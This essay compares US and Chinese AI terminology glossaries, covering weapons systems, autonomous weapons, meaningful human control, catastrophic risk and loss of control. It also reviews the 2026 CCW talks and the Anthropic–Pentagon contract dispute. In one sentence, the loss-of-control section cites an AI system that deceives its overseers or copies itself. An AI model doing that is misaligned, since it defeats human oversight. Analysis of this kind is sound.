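
They first promise to keep AI out of the **weapons systems** on a disputed coast. The American definition of a weapons system covers the weapons and whatever they need to operate independently, including "materials, services, personnel" and a way to deliver them. The Chinese definition is a working combination of "several functionally interrelated weapons, technical equipment, etc." An AI program that schedules repair crews for a missile battery is arguably part of the system under the American definition, because the crews and their services are. Under the Chinese definition it probably isn't, although the "etc." leaves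 room for argument. The Chinese glossary also defines a weapon as a device used to attack or defend. The American glossary has a heading for weapons but defines only ammunition and equipment under it, so its definition of a weapons system relies on an undefined word.

Suppose the United States and China also promise not to fly **unmanned systems** over an island. Both glossaries define the term almost identically, as an electro-mechanical system that carries out missions with no human operator aboard. But the American glossary excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, an exception missing from the Chinese one. If the United States then tested a cruise missile over the island, China could call it a breach and the United States could deny it, each citing its own glossary. The American glossary is also inconsistent, since it quotes a definition of a guided missile as "an unmanned vehicle".

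A promise not to supply **artificial intelligence** to armed groups would mean different things under the American and Chinese definitions. The American definition is "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The Chinese one covers "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence. Supplying a working target-recognition program would break the promise under either definition. Supplying a manual on how to train one would break it under the Chinese definition, which includes methods, but would be hard to call a breach under the American one.

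The American entry on **autonomous weapons** quotes the Department of Defense's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention", including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Chinese entry quotes a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022 instead of giving a definition of that sort. The paper sorts autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, to be prohibited, and acceptable ones, to be regulated. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without any human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances, and it learns in ways that humans cannot predict.

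Under the American definition, a promise to give up autonomous weapons would cover a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them on its own, even if its crew could call it back. If the promise covered only what the Chinese entry calls unacceptable, the crew's ability to call the drone back would be enough to exempt it. The American entry on autonomy itself is also broader. It allows an autonomous system to have "minimal supervision", whereas the Chinese entry on autonomous control describes a system that acts with no human intervention.

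The Chinese definition of **meaningful human control** is in one respect stricter than the American one, because it requires a human to confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on, and before it strikes. The Chinese authors note that this is "not an official military term" and offer the definition as their own understanding. The American authors borrow theirs from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough to be sure that the action is lawful, and designers and trainers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively.

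Suppose a ship's captain, warned of an attack, switches on a well-tested gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. This arguably meets the American test, because the captain made an informed decision, but it fails the Chinese test, because nobody confirms the individual targets. Suppose instead that a tired officer clicks "confirm" three times in five seconds, knowing nothing about the target except that a machine has marked it. That satisfies the wording of the Chinese entry but fails the American test. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control, keep the promise as they understood it, and still have grounds to accuse each other of cheating.

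Neither side's definitions are always broader. The Chinese entry on **intelligent weapons**, for example, covers any weapon in which AI, sensors and automation provide some ability to recognise, track and attack targets, while the American glossary defines intelligence only for unmanned systems. A crewed tank with software that picks out enemy vehicles is therefore an intelligent weapon under the Chinese definition, but the American entry does not cover it.

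### Words that change in translation

Some differences appear only when one compares the Chinese glossary's two language versions. The best-known difficulty is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for the prevention of accidents and "security" for protection against attackers, and a system can have one without the other. If a Chinese official promises that an armed drone will be *anquan*, one American might expect tests showing that it doesn't hit the wrong target, while another might expect protection against hackers.

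The Chinese experts have not settled on one translation. The original text, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), and the group's later work on AI risks use *anquan* in a stock phrase with *kekao* (reliable) and *kekong* (controllable). The English changes from place to place:

| Chinese phrase | Where it appears | English version |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan, kexin, kekao, kekong* | Acceptable autonomous weapons, 2024 | "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably" |
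| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | The aim of regulating such weapons, 2024 | "secure, reliable, manageable" |
| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | Measures against loss of control, 2025 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |

The first two rows come from the same Chinese government paper. The translators probably took the second from China's official English text and translated the first themselves. The change from "controllable" to "manageable" may matter more than the one from "safe" to "secure", because many of the proposed limits on these weapons concern human control, and a weapon can be manageable, in the ordinary English sense, even if no one can stop it in time.

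The two versions also differ in other terms. In the English version, an acceptable autonomous weapon must "allow human intervention at any time", while the Chinese text requires that humans be able to halt it at any time. A drone that an operator can redirect to another target but cannot stop allows intervention without allowing a halt. The Chinese heading for "meaningful human control" literally means "purposeful human control", which could suggest to a Chinese reader that the human needs an aim, rather than that the control must be substantial. The English entry on weapons refers to devices used to "directly kill", but the Chinese verb, *shashang*, also covers wounding.

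Neither glossary has an entry for "intelligentized" warfare (*zhinenghua*, 智能化), the PLA's main term for war with AI. PLA writers describe warfare as moving from an "informatized" stage, built on data and networks, to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI is part of everything an armed force does. Yuan (2026) calls AI critical to the PLA's pursuit of this change and lists data analysis, reconnaissance, battlefield cognition and unmanned combat among its uses. Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese terminology group, writes in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization". Americans have phrases for parts of this idea, such as "AI-enabled" or "autonomous", but no settled term for the whole.

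The term "intelligentized" can describe a Chinese brigade that has a swarm of armed drones or one that has bought software for its warehouses. An American analyst who reads the term could therefore picture the drones when the brigade has the software, or the reverse. A better translation would not reveal which the brigade has.

### Defining catastrophe and loss of control

After the first glossaries, the dialogue turned from weapons to risks. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). That March, Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary, including catastrophic and existential risk, intentional and unintentional escalation, and strategic stability.

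The American glossary defines catastrophic risk unusually exactly, as the risk of an event that would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The population threshold is therefore about 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. If the two governments promised to warn each other of catastrophic risks in this sense, a danger to 100 million people would meet that threshold if they were all American but not if they were all Chinese. Existential risk is defined by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. Many researchers reserve that term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, so an American official using this glossary could be misunderstood by other Americans.

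The definition of another new term, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", includes mutual ignorance. One form of the crisis is a failure that a government cannot quickly contain. The other form does not require a malfunction. It occurs when a government uses an AI-powered system, deliberately or not, while governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

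The two sides then defined "loss of control". The Chinese entry, dated 28 December 2025, appeared in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The military lawyer Li Qiang, who wrote it, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one from dictionaries and a government safety framework. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American entry covers only the second case, in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because the system deceives them or copies itself.

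Suppose an American patrol drone misreads its map and crosses a border while its operator is watching and can still turn it around. The drone has failed to do what its owners intended, so they have lost control of it under the Chinese definition but not the American one. If both countries had promised to report every loss of control, China would expect a report, but the United States might see no reason to make one.

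Li also lists cases in which terrorists use an AI model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would more often call this misuse, since the model may be doing what its user asks. The Chinese text of that passage warns of a lack of effective management, but the English version mistakenly reverses the meaning by warning of what may happen "without insufficient management".

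The teams discussed the term again in Munich in February 2026, in a round that was partly about clarifying it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). Xiao and colleagues reported that by June the two sides had held 14 rounds of talks and each had produced three terminology reports.

### What a joint nuclear glossary changed

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed on a single glossary of nuclear terms rather than writing parallel ones. China led the work, and the five published a first version in 2015 and a second in 2022. Xiao Qian told the Brookings audience that the 2022 version followed ten years of difficult discussions, and that it encouraged the AI teams because if five governments could agree on such sensitive words, perhaps China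 and the United States could too.

That encouragement is the easiest effect of the nuclear glossary to identify. It is hard to name a weapon that the glossary led one of the five states to give up, or a crisis that it helped them handle better. China kept enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and Russia made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Neither case involved a misunderstood technical term, so a glossary could hardly have helped.

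Governments also agree more easily on technical terms than on the terms that divide them. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports one analyst's view that an earlier nuclear glossary defined key technical concepts precisely but left out more general terms on which American and Chinese thinking differs. The omissions included "arms race" and the distinction between deterrence (using nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo) and compellence (using them to change it). The analyst noted that deterrence and compellence can be impossible to separate in practice. If one state attacks with conventional forces and the other answers with a nuclear threat, they may disagree about who is defending the status quo.

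The meaning of a familiar term can change when a government's interests or its experts' views change. Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar who has also taken part in the AI dialogue, gives an example in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. In past talks, American scholars had said that the United States could accept "mutual vulnerability" with China, meaning that each could strike back after a nuclear attack. A well-known American scholar later redefined the term, saying that the United States could accept a Chinese second strike with a few warheads, but not one with dozens or hundreds. Both sides had known the earlier meaning, but this scholar was prepared to accept less vulnerability, possibly because China had more warheads.

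### Whether governments want clear words

A sceptic could say that governments are deliberately vague, because a vague promise earns them credit without restricting what they can do. The glossaries contain some evidence for this. The Chinese definition of transparency adds that "it shall not be harmful to national interests", which would let a government withhold almost anything and still call itself transparent. The list of features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable is explicitly open-ended. The US Department of Defense requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the American glossary does not define "appropriate".

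Both glossaries are more exact about human control where they depart from official language. The Chinese scholars' own account specifies when a person must confirm an attack, and the American glossary's three-part test comes from two researchers. The official American definition of an autonomous weapon is precise, but the United States has not promised to give up such weapons. Qi explains that the policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department can therefore define the term clearly without giving up any weapons, though the reviews add some paperwork. These few entries fit the sceptic's account well, but they cannot prove that the vagueness is deliberate.

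Dong Ting, a participant in the dialogue, argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk had become a matter of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the accounts that suit them. Dong still thought it better to treat this competition as a way of learning about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle to governing it.

The participants' case for the glossaries holds even if governments do not want clarity. If an American negotiator knows that China's definition of "unacceptable autonomous weapons" excludes anything with an off switch, they can ask for a different phrase, or at least avoid reporting to Washington that China has offered to ban autonomous weapons. Either is useful even if China never changes its definition. It also helps negotiators to know that a term is vague rather than assume it is clear.

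The teams could also test their understanding on specific cases. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without revealing which country it belonged to, and in some later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. According to Schneider, the games showed where the two sides disagreed and had misread each other. Cases are probably a better test than definitions, because people who agree on a definition may still disagree about how it applies to a particular drone.

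Meserole thought the most valuable documents were early memos in which each side described how it believed AI systems could fail. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures and will skip the safeguards has a reason to cut corners too. The memos showed each side that the other's experts did understand them, and Meserole believed this had helped to answer those who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. There is no independent evidence that the memos changed what either military did. Still, information about how careful a rival intends to be seems more likely to slow a race than information about who is ahead. However, a government that planned to cut corners could let its scholars write the same memo, a weakness that Baliga and Sjöström found generally in messages that are easy to send.

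In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Forrest traced this agreement to the glossary, but the timing counts against that explanation. Brookings had reported in the spring, months before the glossaries came out, that the experts already agreed on the principle. The dialogue may have helped to prepare the agreement, but the two presidents did not need a shared definition of human control to reach it.

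The two governments may need a shared definition of human control to put it into practice. Qi points out that AI enters nuclear forces at many points in a large system of people and machines, so keeping it out of the decision to launch solves only part of the problem. For example, a program might sort satellite data and decide which possible missile launches an officer sees. If a president still gave any order to fire, each government could say that a human was in control. The test in the American glossary would be whether the president knew enough about the warning to make an informed decision. Under the Chinese glossary, it would matter whether a person had confirmed the target before the strike, which an officer could do without ever learning what the program had left out.

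## How the three governments define an autonomous weapon

Governments do not have to follow the definitions in the experts' glossaries. They use their own wording in rules for their armed forces and in papers for United Nations talks in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, China, India and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

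The talks are a good test of whether a lack of shared vocabulary or conflicting interests do more to prevent agreement. Delegates first accepted a common definition of an autonomous weapon on 4 September 2026, but on 21 November they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

### The United States: who must approve a weapon

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. Its definitions determine which weapons need approval from senior officials.

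The American glossary took its definition of an autonomous weapon from this directive, which also defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a general type of ship does not count as one. A missile that an officer sends after three particular frigates is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any frigate it finds is autonomous.

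Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

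Reviewers must check that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), calls this phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, but the Arms Control Association points out that neither version of the directive explains it. Reviewers also check more specific things, such as whether the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intends, and whether trained operators can easily switch its functions on and off. A foreign government still cannot tell from the directive whether American officials would accept a single human decision at launch as enough judgment for a particular weapon.

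On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. The essay argues that the definition should also count the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

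The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since. Congress may also intervene. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved a framework that emphasises human judgment but urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A rival that reads the 2023 text therefore cannot know how long it will apply.

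### China: five conditions at once

In April 2018 China sent the Geneva talks a position paper that described autonomous weapons "very narrowly", as Lawfare put it. The paper listed the five features that the Chinese glossary gives for unacceptable weapons: lethality, no human control, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate killing and unpredictable learning. On 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave states free to develop and build them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

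In 2018 China used the five features to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the Chinese glossary quotes, describes the subject more broadly, as autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload, and uses the five features only to identify the "unacceptable" group within it. People must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time.

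China's paper proposes to ban only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". It also says that the characteristics are "not limited to" these five, but adding more would narrow the ban, because a weapon must have every characteristic on the list. The paper's categories of acceptable and unacceptable weapons also leave a gap. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that attacks only warships and never learns, does not count as acceptable because people cannot suspend it, yet it lacks two of the five characteristics that would make it unacceptable.

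China openly argues that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and that each state should choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. An American official could agree with both points.

### India: more time, and no separate treaty

India explained its position at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, a week after delegates had accepted the common definition. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Indian ambassador called the agreed text "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". The ambassador offered no separate Indian definition, so the agreed one is the best guide to what India accepts.

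The ambassador argued for going slowly because the technology is changing quickly, states live in "different security realities", and rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies. India therefore wanted the Geneva group to have enough time to continue deliberating. It also opposed parallel sets of rules outside the CCW, which India values because the major military powers belong to it.

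These reasons would apply to almost any definition. A government that thinks a treaty could hold back its research, or that it faces greater dangers than the treaty's keenest supporters do, will not change its mind because the drafters define "autonomous" more clearly. India's insistence on the CCW also matters because the states that want a ban could write a treaty among themselves elsewhere, but inside the CCW they need the consent of every party, including India.

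The definition that India accepted began as a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which conducts the talks. The December 2025 version, in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

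According to a United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained the nearly final wording on 4 September. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. It does not cover a weapon that can attack only a particular group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects belong to that class, the definition applies. This distinction is very close to the one in the American directive.

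### One weapon under each definition

The American and Chinese glossaries treat the radar-hunting drone differently, and the same example can be used to test the official texts. Suppose the drone is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for air-defence radars of a certain type, chooses one and dives at it. Its operator can watch on a screen and call it back. Its software does not learn during the flight.

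Under the American directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon because the operator has specified only a type of target. It counts as "operator-supervised" because the operator can call it back. It attacks instead of defending a base or vehicle, so the exemption for defensive weapons doesn't apply. The department could buy it only after the senior reviews or a waiver.

The munition clearly has only one of China's five features, a lethal payload. It would not have counted as a lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 paper. It is an acceptable weapon under the 2022 paper if the operator can really stop it at any time. The Geneva definition covers it, so India and the other parties accept that it is the kind of weapon they are discussing, but this doesn't oblige any of them to give it up.

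The results change less than one might expect if the munition is more dangerous:

| Version of the munition | Autonomous under the US directive? | All five Chinese features? | Within the Geneva definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can strike only the radar its operator picked | No | No | No |
| Picks its own radar, and the operator can recall it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Picks its own radar, and nobody can recall it | Yes | No | Yes |
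| Attacks anything, learns unpredictably, and nobody can recall it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could pick its own radar, but orders forbid it | Unclear | No | Yes |

China's proposed ban would cover only the munition in the fourth row. Hardly any commander would want that munition, because it would be as likely to attack its owner's troops as the enemy's. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. An armed force that did want one could avoid the ban by adding a working off switch. A treaty based on China's definition would therefore forbid almost nothing that armed forces are likely to build.

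China can answer that narrow bans have worked before. Its paper cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers designed to permanently blind people but allows military use of lasers for other purposes. States accepted that ban partly because they gave up little by doing so. Armed forces might also become more interested in weapons that keep learning after launch. But the protocol applies to a weapon with one objectionable purpose, and a state cannot avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

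The last row of the table describes a real problem. Some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so a munition with a forbidden autonomous mode fits both definitions. An American official could honestly call it semi-autonomous, and a Chinese official could honestly reply that the Geneva definition covers it. Neither could tell by inspecting the munition whether its owner would keep the autonomous mode off in a war.

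### How the Geneva text reached consensus

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled. The group could therefore discuss what a rule might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. It met formally for 30 days over three years. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised as delegates responded.

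One long argument was about the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, sets out the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. China had argued in 2022 that discussions that departed from lethality would go against the CCW's goal. The December 2025 draft kept the word, as China preferred, but the word no longer excluded much, since the draft added that a weapon isn't excluded just because it can be used without killing, for example to destroy equipment.

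The draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American word "judgment" with "control", which many other states prefer. States were to restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They were also to make sure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall could meet this condition by destroying itself at the end of its flight.

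In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu named the definition and human control among the main disagreements and thought consensus might not be possible. The group still adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The group reached consensus by removing material. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should apply judgment and control. The United States was more satisfied. It said that a common definition had "long eluded"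 the group, partly because the technology was advancing fast, and praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment.

Delegates also made clear that the agreed text did not bind them. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It added that "control and human judgment" need not mean constant direct control of a weapon. Russia welcomed the report but still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control.

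### What the conference decided in November

The CCW's parties held a review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland pressed hardest for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The push for a protocol failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

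The conference then gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. The official text is in the conference's final document, which delegates approved from draft CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1. The decision goes further than the group's earlier task, which was to formulate "elements". But the parties will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The group must "elaborate by consensus", so any state can block a rule during drafting as well as at the end.

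The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Both reactions are fair, because the parties agreed to write a text but did not settle its purpose.

### How the three states voted and signed elsewhere

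The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against. Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and this one mainly called for attention to the issue and asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a later resolution on the same weapons in an Assembly committee.

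In 2023 the United States launched a set of voluntary rules, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and India did not.

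The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produces non-binding documents. The United States and China endorsed the first, a "call to action" issued in The Hague in February 2023, but India did not. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China and India did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 states endorsed the final document, but neither the United States nor China did.

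Endorsing a document commits a government to little, so these records are better evidence of diplomacy than of weapons. But they show that governments changed position without changing their definitions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and, after a new administration took office, voted against the later one, with the same definition in place both times. China likewise endorsed one REAIM document and declined to endorse the next without publishing a new definition. Differences between the resolutions and between the summit documents may explain part of these shifts.

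### Did definitions cause the deadlock?

Disagreement over definitions made a treaty harder to negotiate, but it doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle. A government can't sensibly accept a ban without knowing which of its weapons the ban covers, and an ordinary loitering munition counts as an autonomous weapon under some of the American, Chinese and Geneva definitions but not others. China wrote in 2022 that the definition was "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". If the definition had been the main obstacle, the agreement of 4 September should have made a treaty much easier to negotiate. The states that opposed binding rules accepted the definition and continued to oppose such rules. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, and that argument doesn't depend on which weapons count as autonomous.

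The September agreement may have been too weak to be a fair test. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization", and the December draft allowed for later changes and for the exclusion of certain types of weapon. Delegates may have accepted a broad definition because no prohibition depended on it. If so, the argument about words could return in 2027, when drafters attach rules to the definition and states look for ways to keep particular weapons outside it. That would still suggest that governments choose definitions to protect weapons they want to keep, rather than that they oppose a treaty because they have misunderstood a word.

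China's definition fits this explanation best. It lets China support a ban while keeping nearly every weapon it might want, including drone swarms like those its air force was testing in 2018. But the evidence is circumstantial, since a government that sincerely wanted a first, limited treaty might also begin with the weapons everyone can give up. The American directive defines autonomous weapons broadly but doesn't ban them, which gives officials similar freedom.

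The talks may still have helped rivals understand each other better. Delegates now know that the American directive and the Geneva definition treat "any radar of this type" in the same way, and which states consider human control each government's own decision. All three governments have also asked for more exchanges about how states apply their rules. China proposed case studies and scenario workshops in 2022. India wanted the Geneva group to discuss how states apply the agreed text at home. The United States suggested voluntary exchanges on how states meet their legal obligations, and called them "a confidence building and transparency measure". Each government would choose what to show, so these exchanges would reveal more about its procedures than about its weapons software.

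## Disputes between AI companies and armed forces over what the words permit

Governments also argue about words with the companies that supply their AI. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, failed to agree on contract terms. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, the department declared it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

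The department and Anthropic had worked together for more than a year, wrote to each other in English, and exchanged draft clauses for three months, so translation and foreign secrecy cannot explain this failure.

### From Project Maven to a willing supplier

An earlier dispute took place inside Google. In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone footage, and hired Google to help. Google called the work "non-offensive" because people reviewed the images that the software flagged. Thousands of its employees disagreed and signed a protest letter in 2018. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) quotes their demand for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology".

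Software that finds trucks in drone footage can help an officer protect a convoy or bomb one. Google's managers classified the software by what it did, while employees protesting the company's military contract considered what it might contribute to. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *Eye to Eye in AI* (2022) that policymakers and engineers still lacked a shared understanding of modern AI, and that the US Defense Department and its suppliers needed to align their priorities. Anthropic's case differed from Google's because Anthropic wanted to do military work and objected to only a small part of it.

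### What Anthropic and the department each wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". At first, the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

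That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes the same memorandum as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which would not reassure Chinese officials about American intentions.

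Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats implied conflicting judgments of Claude, as both dangerous and essential.

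Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the department's latest offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

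### Whether they disagreed about meaning

The department did not publicly ask for the uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Anthropic and the department did not mean quite the same thing by these phrases.

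The difference is clearest for surveillance. Amodei argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless by itself, into a detailed portrait of any American (Fortune, 2026). If obtaining and combining such data is legal, a promise to obey the law permits the practice that worried him. Amodei's phrase covered surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen as well as the illegal surveillance that Parnell's phrase covered.

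Both sides seem to have understood this difference by the end. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Amodei told the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, that American law does permit domestic surveillance. In an internal memo summarised by Coinlive, Amodei wrote that the department had offered late in the talks to delete a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". If that is accurate, both sides knew what the clause did. The department may still have had an innocent reason for the offer, since foreign intelligence work also involves data in bulk.

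The language about weapons was looser. Anthropic's policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", while its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) referred to "fully autonomous weapons". The department's Directive 3000.09 defines neither phrase. The radar-hunting munition that an operator can recall is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but Parnell could say that it has human involvement, and Anthropic could argue that it is or isn't "fully" autonomous. The two sides could therefore have agreed to any of these terms and still disagreed about whether they covered the munition.

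Michael also rejected Amodei's attempt to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, writing that "there is no distinction in our world." The directive does distinguish between them, since it exempts some defensive weapons. Michael may have meant that the same Claude model would serve both kinds of weapon, which is a reasonable but separate point about software.

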